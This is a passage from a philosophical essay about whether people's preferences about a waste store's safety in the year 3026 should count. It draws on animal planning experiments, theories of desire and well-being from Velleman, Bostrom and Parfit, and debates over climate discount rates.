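Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021), in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future*, designed an experiment in which the simple rule and real planning would lead to different choices. Eurasian jays visited three rooms in rotation over nine days, and food was available every other day, so a room could have had food on two of three visits but be due to have none on the next. A jay that planned ahead should hide food there, while one that followed the simple rule should hide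 it somewhere else. The birds spread their food roughly evenly among the rooms. The experiment used only eight or nine birds, and the rotation may have been too hard to follow, so this doesn't prove that jays can't plan, but it does make the breakfast result less secure. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* mentions that another species, the Canada jay, failed to repeat the breakfast result, which weakens it further.

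Suddendorf and Corballis also dispute a claim that jays anticipate which food they will want later. According to *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, they object that the birds didn't prefer to store the food that would become more desirable.

### Tools and tokens

Jays hide food by nature, so a jay that can plan its food stores might be unable to plan anything else. Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call tested bonobos and orangutans with tools instead, in *Apes save tools for future use* (2006). The apes first learned to use a tool to get a treat out of an apparatus. The experimenters then blocked the apparatus, let the apes choose from two suitable tools and six unsuitable ones, and sent them to another room for an hour.

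On average, the apes returned with a suitable tool and got the treat only about 30 per cent of the time, according to Live Science's *In the Tool Shed, Apes Plan Ahead*. Choosing at random would have produced a suitable tool a quarter of the time, but the ape also had to carry it out and remember to bring it back. But an orangutan named Dokana succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts, Scientific American's *Apes Able to Think Ahead* reports. When the wait was 14 hours, she brought back a suitable tool in 7 of 11 attempts, and a bonobo named Kuno did so in 8 of 12.

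Ravens were more consistent. In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, Kabadayi and Osvath taught ravens to open a box with a stone and to trade a token with a person for food. The birds then had to pick the stone or token from a tray with three useless objects, and wait before they could use it. With a 15-minute wait, they chose and used the stone in 79 per cent of trials, even though one bird had learned to open the box without it. With a 17-hour wait, they succeeded in 89 per cent of trials with the stone and 96 per cent with the token. When the tray also held a small treat they could eat at once, they passed it up for the stone or token about three times in four.

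These are impressive figures from only five birds, but it isn't clear that the ravens were thinking about the next day. They had practised trading the token 35 times before the tests began. It might have become attractive in itself, as a click becomes rewarding to an animal that has often heard one before being fed. A raven could have taken the token because it was the most attractive thing on the tray, then traded it when the right person turned up the next day because that had worked before. Jonathan Redshaw and colleagues raised the possibility of such simpler explanations in 2017. *Great apes can defer exchange*, a study of chimpanzees and orangutans that saved tokens, concedes that training may explain those apes' choices too.

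Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated an animal that learns only by association. For each object or situation, the program stores how rewarding each action has been and how valuable the object or situation itself has become. It updates both from experience, like the baby in the juice example. The simulations reproduced the main patterns in the ape and raven experiments. Lind concludes that we can't rule out association as a complete explanation, which doesn't mean that the animals relied on it.

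Kabadayi and Osvath argue against this explanation. When the ravens could use the object straight away, they chose it over the small treat every time, compared with about 73 per cent of the time when they had to wait 15 minutes. If the object were merely attractive in itself, the wait shouldn't have mattered. But Lind notes that the experimenters ran the no-wait test last. By then the birds had earned more rewards with the stone and the token, so both may have become more attractive.

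The strongest recent evidence comes from New Caledonian crows. Clayton's experiments suggest that jays plan, while Suddendorf doubts that animals do. They worked together on a spoon test for the crows and registered its design in advance. According to *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, the crows prepared for several possible situations, and the experiment included controls for simple association that the ape experiments lacked. The review still calls the evidence for planning in animals "highly controversial".

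Even if all these animals were planning, they planned no further ahead than the next day. The ravens' 17 hours is the longest wait in these tests, and a thousand years is about half a million times as long. A Clark's nutcracker may eat seeds nine months after hiding them, but, as with the squirrel, that doesn't show that it was planning for next summer when it hid them.

The animals had also met the relevant need or reward before. The jays had gone without breakfast in the room where they later hid food, and the ravens had already eaten what was in the box. Scrub-jays that have stolen food from other jays are a partial exception. If another bird watches them hide food, they move it later when they are alone. Jays that have never stolen hardly ever do this. The experimenters didn't let the birds recover the food they had moved, so the birds can't have learned to move it by being rewarded.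 These jays seem to have used what they knew about taking food to avoid losing it. If so, an animal can use its experience of one side of an event when it is on the other side, a little like a resident who has been ill from bad water and wants to spare somebody else.

### A cow's stake in next year

What happens in January may affect a squirrel's interests even if the squirrel has no preference about it. Philosophers disagree about whether an animal can have a stake in a future it can't conceive, and they usually approach the question by asking whether a painless death is bad for the animal.

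In "Well-Being and Time" (1991), David Velleman argued that death isn't bad for a cow. How well a person's life goes as a whole isn't just the sum of how well its moments go. A life that starts in misery and ends in happiness seems better than one that goes the other way, even if the good and bad moments are equal. Velleman thought a cow can't care how its life goes as a whole, because it can't think of itself as having a past and a future. He also held that nothing is good in itself for a creature that can't care about it. So the cow's good moments don't add up to anything that is good for the cow, and an early death doesn't deprive it of a larger total.

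The philosopher Ruth Cigman had reached a similar conclusion in 1981, using an idea from Bernard Williams. Most desires are conditional on being alive. A woman may want dinner this evening if she is still here, but she doesn't go on living in order to have it. Wanting to see her daughter grow up, however, gives her a reason to go on living. Cigman argued that death is a misfortune only for creatures that can have desires that give them a reason to live, and that animals can't have such desires because they can't grasp long-term possibilities or value life itself.

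A common reply is that death is bad because of what it takes away. If a cow would have had five more contented years, it has lost those years even if it could never have thought about them, just as a vitamin deficiency can harm a cow that has no concept of vitamins. Tom Regan made a related distinction between taking an interest in something and that thing's being in one's interest. Newborn babies are also a problem for Cigman's argument, at least if what matters is which desires a creature can have now, because few people would deny that a baby's death is a misfortune for the baby. Velleman can say that each of ten painful days is bad for a cow. But if the harms of separate days can't be added together, he can't easily explain why a vet should prefer a treatment that hurts for one day to another that hurts for ten.

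These replies make it plausible that a cow has a stake in next year, but they don't show that the residents have a stake in 3026. The five lost years would have been part of the cow's own life, but nobody now alive will be drinking the valley's water in a thousand years. The residents can have a stake in that water only if they care about it, which requires being able to think about a time beyond their own lives. The people of 3026 will have a stake in it whatever anyone thinks now.

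### More like the rat than the squirrel

People can think about dates that no animal can, because they have language, arithmetic and written records. A resident can subtract 2026 from 3026, look up how long the waste will stay dangerous and compare the two figures without being able to picture the valley. If an engineer then tells her that the waste will be harmless by 2900, she may decide that the cheap store is good enough. Her vote would then depend on what she expects in 3026, just as the rats' pressing depended on which food they expected. As far as we know, this makes her unlike the squirrel.

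But Ruth may still be like the thirsty rats, which could connect an action with its outcome but hadn't learned what the outcome was worth to them. She judges the durable store worth the money yet votes for the cheap one, and more arithmetic won't make her care. The experimenters could teach the rats what the outcome was worth by giving them a drink, but Ruth can't experience the year 3026.

If people differ from jays and rats only in degree, we should expect their preferences to become less definite as they get further from their experience. A resident might have a clear preference about her pension, a fainter one about the valley in 2126, and hardly any about the valley in 3026. This would support the view that preferences about the far future are built from short-term practice, but it would also make it hard to name a date beyond which people have no preferences. And if jays can have a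 preference about tomorrow's breakfast without language, we shouldn't dismiss a person's preference about 3026 just because it is crude.

The difference between people and other animals might instead be one of kind. If people can apply general rules to any date, as supporters of the direct-concern view argue, an animal's failure to plan beyond the next morning is very little evidence of how far human preferences can reach. Incentive learning would also be weaker evidence for the practice view, since people can learn what an outcome is worth in ways that rats can't. But people who can form a preference about any date haven't necessarily formed one, so the direct-concern view would still need evidence that people do care about 3026.

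People may be able to represent futures that animals can't represent at all, yet differ from animals only in degree in how they come to value them. Nothing in the animal experiments resembles writing down a date a thousand years away. But people, like animals, misjudge what they will want in a state they aren't in. For example, someone who shops straight after a large meal may buy too little food. If this is right, the residents can think precisely about the year 3026, but how much they care about it will depend on short-term experiences such as thirst, illness and looking after other people. What they learn from those experiences, though, isn't tied to any particular year.

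The council could try something like the rat experiment. All the residents would read the same accurate account of what a leak does, and then half of them, chosen at random, would spend a week in a town where waste buried generations ago has spoiled the water. If the visitors then voted for the durable store much more often than those who stayed at home, although both groups still gave the same answers about what would happen in 3026, the account alone would not have been enough to teach people what clean water was worth to them.

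## Whether a preference must be practised or stable to count

The fourth premise of the practice argument is that a preference carries little weight if practice does not settle it. Even if the other three premises are true, the council must still decide whether the residents' preferences about 3026 give it any reason to choose one store over the other.

Where a preference came from doesn't settle whether it counts. A man may love Welsh only because his parents spoke it to him, and if he had grown up in Lisbon he would have loved Portuguese instead. A council that plans to close the last Welsh-speaking school still has a reason to keep it open, because people like him would mind losing it, even if their attachment is just a habit. A preference's origin matters when it points to some other fault. If a salesman lied to Ruth about the cheap store, we can disregard her preference for it, because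 she would change her mind if she knew the truth.

Some faults might disqualify a preference whatever its origin. The person may know too little about what she is choosing, or she may keep changing her mind. The preference may be very faint, or the outcome may have no bearing on her life. Preferences about the year 3026 seem open to all four objections.

### A burial at sea

In *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a sailor called Simbad who had always wanted a burial at sea. In the last week of his life, he decided that he would rather lie in the churchyard beside his wife. Nobody practises being buried or finds out afterwards whether they chose well. Yet few people would say that Simbad's friends can ignore what he wanted, which suggests that a preference can count without practice.

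Simbad's wish drew on a lifetime's experience, although he had never tried the outcome. As a defender of the practice view could point out, he had been to funerals and knew what the sea and his family meant to him. A resident's wish that nobody should drink poisoned water also draws on a lifetime's experience, without the resident ever having tried the outcome.

Ignorance is a better reason than inexperience to give a preference less weight, and Bostrom allows that well-informed desires may count for more. But ignorance about the year 3026 is a much stronger reason to discount a preference about the valley's language than one about its water.

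Bostrom uses a simpler case to test how much stability matters. Alice and Bob each live for two hours, and long after their deaths someone has to paint a wall in a single colour. Alice wanted it yellow all her life, while Bob wanted it blue for his first hour and green for his second. Their desires were equally strong and well informed, and nobody else cares about the wall. Bostrom assumes, without arguing for it, that satisfying a desire is good even if the person never learns of it. He asks which colour would be best.

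If each desire counted equally, yellow, blue and green would be equally good, and Bob could contribute twice as much satisfied desire as Alice just by changing his mind. A man whose favourite shade drifted gradually from blue to green would have infinitely many desires, and would outweigh a thousand people who steadily wanted yellow. Bostrom concludes that, other things being equal, a desire's weight is proportional to how long a person holds it. Alice's desire for yellow counts for 120 minutes, and Bob's desires for blue and green count for 60 each. Bostrom includes only conscious time, since otherwise a man who wanted to be king could strengthen his claim by sleeping for several thousand years.

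This rule apparently implies that Simbad's friends should bury him at sea. Bostrom thinks that in most real cases they shouldn't. Simbad may always have wanted a fitting end to his life and only discovered in the last week what that was, or his friends may see their job as carrying out his final instructions. But if we rule out all such explanations, Bostrom accepts the burial at sea. Many people would still object that a competent person's new decision replaces his old one rather than competing with it. Bostrom argues from the theory of relativity against counting only the most recent desires, but he concedes that this argument doesn't affect the view that only a person's last wishes count.

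If Bostrom is right, changing one's mind reduces the weight of a preference but doesn't remove it. Suppose Ruth favours the durable store for nine months of every year and the cheap one for three. Her preference for the durable store would count three times as much as her preference for the cheap one. If she favoured each for six months, the two would cancel out, and the council would have to decide on other grounds. The rule is harder to apply if she favours whichever store the form in front of her makes more attractive, because she may then have no preference at all when she isn't looking at a form.

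### Wishes nobody is thinking about

Even a resident with a steady preference about the year 3026 will rarely have it in mind. Bostrom calls a desire active while a person is conscious of it and latent the rest of the time. He writes that for years he would gladly have accepted the power to give everyone in the world a chocolate mousse, though the idea had never occurred to him until he wrote that paragraph.

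Most desires are latent most of the time, so it matters a lot whether latent desires count. One argument for counting them is that killing people is wrong even when they aren't thinking about staying alive. Bostrom replies that killing someone also frustrates their active desires, such as the desire to go on a ski trip they have been looking forward to. The wrongness of killing therefore doesn't prove that latent desires count.

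Bostrom also gives an argument against counting latent desires. Suppose Joe has a latent desire to go to the moon. The desire adds nothing while he is in a dreamless sleep, for the same reason that a man who wants to be king gains no stronger claim to the throne by sleeping longer. If latent desires counted whenever a person was conscious, Joe's desire would start to count as soon as he dreamed about chess, which has nothing to do with the moon. Bostrom finds this implausible and leans towards counting only active desires. He admits that people may be tempted to take the argument further and say that only the quality of our experiences matters.

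If Ruth thinks about the year 3026 for ten minutes a year over fifty years, she will have an active preference about it for just over eight hours, so Bostrom's rule gives that preference little weight. But the rule also implies, awkwardly, that the council could make the valley's safety more important by putting up posters that remind everyone of it. We don't normally think that a mother's wish for her children to be safe counts for less on a day when she is too busy to think about it.

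The rule also covers the desires of people who haven't been born, because Bostrom rejects views that count only past and present desires. If a thousand people live in the valley in 3026, and each spends a minute a day wanting clean water, together they will spend twice as long wanting it in one day as Ruth does in fifty years. Someone who thinks faint or fleeting preferences count for little would then have a reason to discount Ruth's preference, but a stronger reason to protect the valley.

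### The stranger who recovers

In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has a disease believed to be fatal. He feels sorry for the stranger and strongly wants him to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger later recovers without Parfit's knowing. The Unrestricted Theory holds that the best life for a person is the one that best fulfils all her desires, so it implies that the recovery makes Parfit's life go better. He finds this implausible and rejects the theory. A more restricted theory counts only people's desires about their own lives.

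Most residents' wishes for the people of 3026 resemble Parfit's wish for the stranger, so on the restricted theory the residents' own lives would go no better if the valley stayed clean. But if an engineer has spent her career designing a store to last 10,000 years and it leaks in 3026, the main project of her life will have failed. Her wish for the store to last is partly about her own life, so the restricted theory can count it.

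The engineer will have been dead for centuries when the store leaks, and philosophers disagree about whether anything can be good or bad for a person after her death. Some say it can't, because there is nobody left to be better or worse off, and a leak can't change a life that is already over. Others reply that the leak doesn't have to change the past to be bad for her. If someone predicts in 2026 that the store will leak in 3026, the prediction may already be true, although nobody can check it for a thousand years. In the same way, a leak could make it true that the engineer had spent her life on something that would fail. Their opponents can accept this and still deny that the failure is bad for her, since nothing in her life felt any different. But then they should also deny that a woman is worse off if her husband deceives her for forty years and she never suspects, which fewer people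 are willing to do.

In *Which Desires are Relevant to Well-Being?* (2017), the philosopher Chris Heathwood distinguishes between being disposed to try to get something and being genuinely attracted to it. He argues that the difference matters to which desires affect a person's well-being. If only attraction counts, Ana gains nothing when the valley stays clean, because she votes for the lower risk without finding it appealing. Ruth also gains nothing, because she thinks a clean valley is better but feels nothing about it. Tomas might gain something, because the thought of a leak distresses him, but only if his wish also passes the other tests.

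A resident's preference can matter even if satisfying it does her no good. Jurors' votes count as views about what the defendant did, whether or not a conviction would make the jurors' own lives better and however strongly they feel. We can treat residents' preferences similarly, as views about which future would be better. It then matters much less that these preferences are weak or concern other people's lives. Ignorance and instability matter more, because they make a view less reliable.

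Treating such preferences as views also avoids counting one person's good twice. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one has far more friends who want her to recover. If satisfying each friend's wish were a further benefit, doctors would have a reason to treat her first. Likewise, if the wishes of people alive today made clean water in 3026 more valuable, a valley few of them care about would deserve less protection than a famous one with the same population.

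### Undecided between two futures

Careful reflection might leave Ruth willing to pay anything from 5 to 400 dollars a year for a clean valley. The durable store costs 30 dollars, and she can't decide whether to vote for it. The council could test whether she regards the durable store and the cheap one as exactly equal by lowering the durable store's price to 25 dollars. If she did, the discount would make the durable store better in her view. But Ruth is still undecided, even though she prefers paying 25 dollars to paying 30. Philosophers call a small improvement like this a sweetening, and if a person stays undecided after one, she didn't regard her options as exactly equal.

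Larger choices can pass the same test. Someone may be unable to choose between a valley of small farms in 3026 and one with a great city, and still be unable to after we add a fine bridge to the city. The test doesn't prove that there is no answer to find, because a woman who would pay exactly 45 dollars, but doesn't know it, might also hesitate at both prices. If she does have gaps in her preferences, though, she still needs some way to act.

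One rule lets her choose any option unless she definitely prefers another available one. Either store would be acceptable under this rule, but it can go wrong over a series of choices. Suppose the town has agreed to buy the durable store at 25 dollars per household. It is undecided between the stores, so it switches to the cheap one. A year later, still undecided, it switches back, but the price is now 30. The rule permitted both switches, yet the town ends up paying 5 dollars more per household for the store it started with. It could prevent this by refusing any option worse than one it has already given up.

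Another rule is to act only when every reasonable valuation supports the action. Given Ruth's range, this rule supports neither store, but the town can't wait for everyone to agree before storing the drums.

Ruth could instead choose the vote whose worst possible mistake is smaller. If a clean valley is really worth 400 dollars a year to her and she votes for the cheap store, she loses 370 dollars' worth of value. If it is worth only 5 and she votes for the durable one, she overpays by 25. She would therefore vote for the durable store, as she would if she used the middle of her range, about 200 dollars. Both methods depend heavily on the top figure. A resident who included one extreme view in her range could justify paying almost any price, so she needs some reason to take that view seriously.

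The town could also put the drums in a temporary store and wait. Waiting makes sense if research or discussion is likely to narrow people's ranges, but the temporary store costs money and may leak. Waiting won't help if the residents have already thought as hard as they can.

An unfinished preference still carries some weight under each of these rules. Ruth would definitely accept the durable store at 3 dollars a year and refuse it at 500. The fourth premise is therefore right about prices within her range, where she has no preference for the council to defer to, but wrong about prices outside it.

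### Whose preferences should set the discount rate

Governments face the same questions when they choose a discount rate for projects that will outlast today's voters. For climate policy, the economist William Nordhaus used a rate of roughly 6 per cent a year, while Nicholas Stern used 1.4 per cent. Kelleher (2017) points out in *Descriptive Versus Prescriptive Discounting in Climate Change Policy Analysis* that Nordhaus therefore valued a given harm a century from now at about a hundredth of what Stern did. Nordhaus took his rate from the returns people can get on investments, and thought ethical arguments like Stern's were irrelevant to it.

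One argument for using market returns is that money spent on the climate could do more good elsewhere. Suppose the government can spend 100 dollars now to produce 1,000 dollars of environmental benefits in a hundred years. If it invested the money at 6 per cent instead, it would have about 34,000 dollars by then. The philosopher John Broome objected, decisively in Kelleher's view, that ordinary investments usually increase pollution and that the investor's return leaves out the harm this does. To correct the figure, we would need to know how bad that later harm is, which already requires a way of weighing harms at different dates.

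The other argument, the democratic one, is that a government should discount the future because its citizens do. Its supporters infer the citizens' rate from how they borrow and save. Nordhaus accused Stern of adopting the outlook of a world planner, "perhaps stoking the dying embers of the British Empire". The economist Martin Weitzman complained that economists should know the difference between their own taste for apples over oranges and other people's.

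*Discounting for Public Policy* (Greaves 2017) collects several replies. A woman who borrows to pay for a holiday shows how she treats her later self, which tells us little about how she may treat strangers. Her impatience may also be irrational, in which case even a government that cares only about her has no clear reason to copy it. And Stern's report contributed to public debate, which is part of democracy, and didn't prevent anyone from voting against him.

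The harder disagreement is over whom a government serves. The economist Stephen Marglin thought it axiomatic that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of its present citizens. Arthur Pigou, writing three decades earlier, called the government a trustee for unborn generations as well. If Pigou was right, the council has to ask what is good for people who haven't been born yet, and it can't settle that by measuring how much the residents care about 3026.

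Even analysts who mean only to follow society's preferences must decide whose preferences to count. Seth Baum, in *Description, prescription and the choice of discount rates*, rejects the democratic argument for following society's preferences because analysts bring in their own views when they define society. Leaving out the people of 3026 is also an ethical decision. A 2023 commentary from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy made a related criticism of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which had used market returns to infer its discount rate for carbon dioxide damage. The commentary argued that the reasons for using market rates may not hold for policies with effects in the far future.

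Kelleher thinks the two sides may be answering different questions. An economist can rank policies by how well they satisfy the present generation's preferences, and market rates are relevant to that. Someone else can rank them by how good they are, counting everybody. The rankings don't contradict each other, and one person could want both. Problems arise when someone offers a ranking by present preferences as the answer to what we ought to do.

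Kelleher (2024), in *Temporal Discounting and Climate Change*, describes a question that preferences can't settle, which is whether later generations have a right to clean air or we have a right to pollute it. Suppose we could bargain with them. If they had the right, we would have to pay them to let us pollute, perhaps by leaving them an investment. If we had the right, they would have to pay us to stop, perhaps by taking over a loan that we had spent. Either bargain could be efficient, in the sense that nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. Similarly, with the waste store, we could know exactly what everyone wants in 2026 and in 3026 and still not know whether the residents owe the valley a safe store or the valley owes them 30 dollars a year.

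Ethical argument doesn't guarantee a discount rate of zero. In *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, Mogensen considers whether we may favour generations closer to us, much as people favour their relatives. He thinks the several apparent limitations of this idea largely disappear when the global community as a whole makes the decision. If he is right, one could give less weight to the year 3026 on principle, which is different from doing so just because most voters do.

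By contrast, in *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson (2023) accepts temporal neutrality and suggests that our descendants may outnumber us by more than 100,000 to one. If so, the far future could matter enormously, although nobody alive today feels strongly about it. He is judging which outcomes are better, and leaves open how much anyone must sacrifice for them.

### The people who will drink the water

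If practice gives preferences their weight, the people of 3026 will have weightier preferences about the valley than anyone alive now, because they will have drunk its water every day and will know what they can put up with. They will also have far more at stake. On almost any account, they have a stronger claim than today's residents to decide how clean the water should be.

Nobody can ask future people what they prefer, and who they will be depends partly on what the town does. Parfit described a community that can use up its resources, which would make life slightly better for two centuries and then much worse for many centuries. The choice would affect whom people met and when they had children, so it would eventually lead to an entirely different population. If the waste store has effects like these, no one who falls ill in 3026 would have been healthy had the town chosen the durable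 store, because she would never have been born. The cheap store would save the residents money and leave nobody worse off than they would otherwise have been.

Some philosophers think that one outcome can't be worse than another unless it is worse for someone. Wilkinson argues that this view has implications that are hard to accept. Suppose we can score people's lives. With the cheap store, 1,000 residents score 81 each and 9,000 later people score 60. With the durable store, the residents score 80 and a different 9,000 later people also score 80. The durable store gives a higher total, a higher average and less inequality. Anyone who denies that it is better has to deny that these three advantages together make an outcome better. Wilkinson suspects that this kind of denial is harder to accept than the claim that the far future can matter most.

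Even if the council could hear from both groups, it wouldn't help much either. The people who would exist if the town built the cheap store might be glad it did, since they would owe their lives to that choice, and the people who would exist if it built the durable store might be just as glad. Their preferences would also depend partly on which store the town had built. But a person can be glad to be alive and still wish that her water didn't make her ill. Both groups would presumably rather be healthy, and the council can act on that without knowing which of them will be born.
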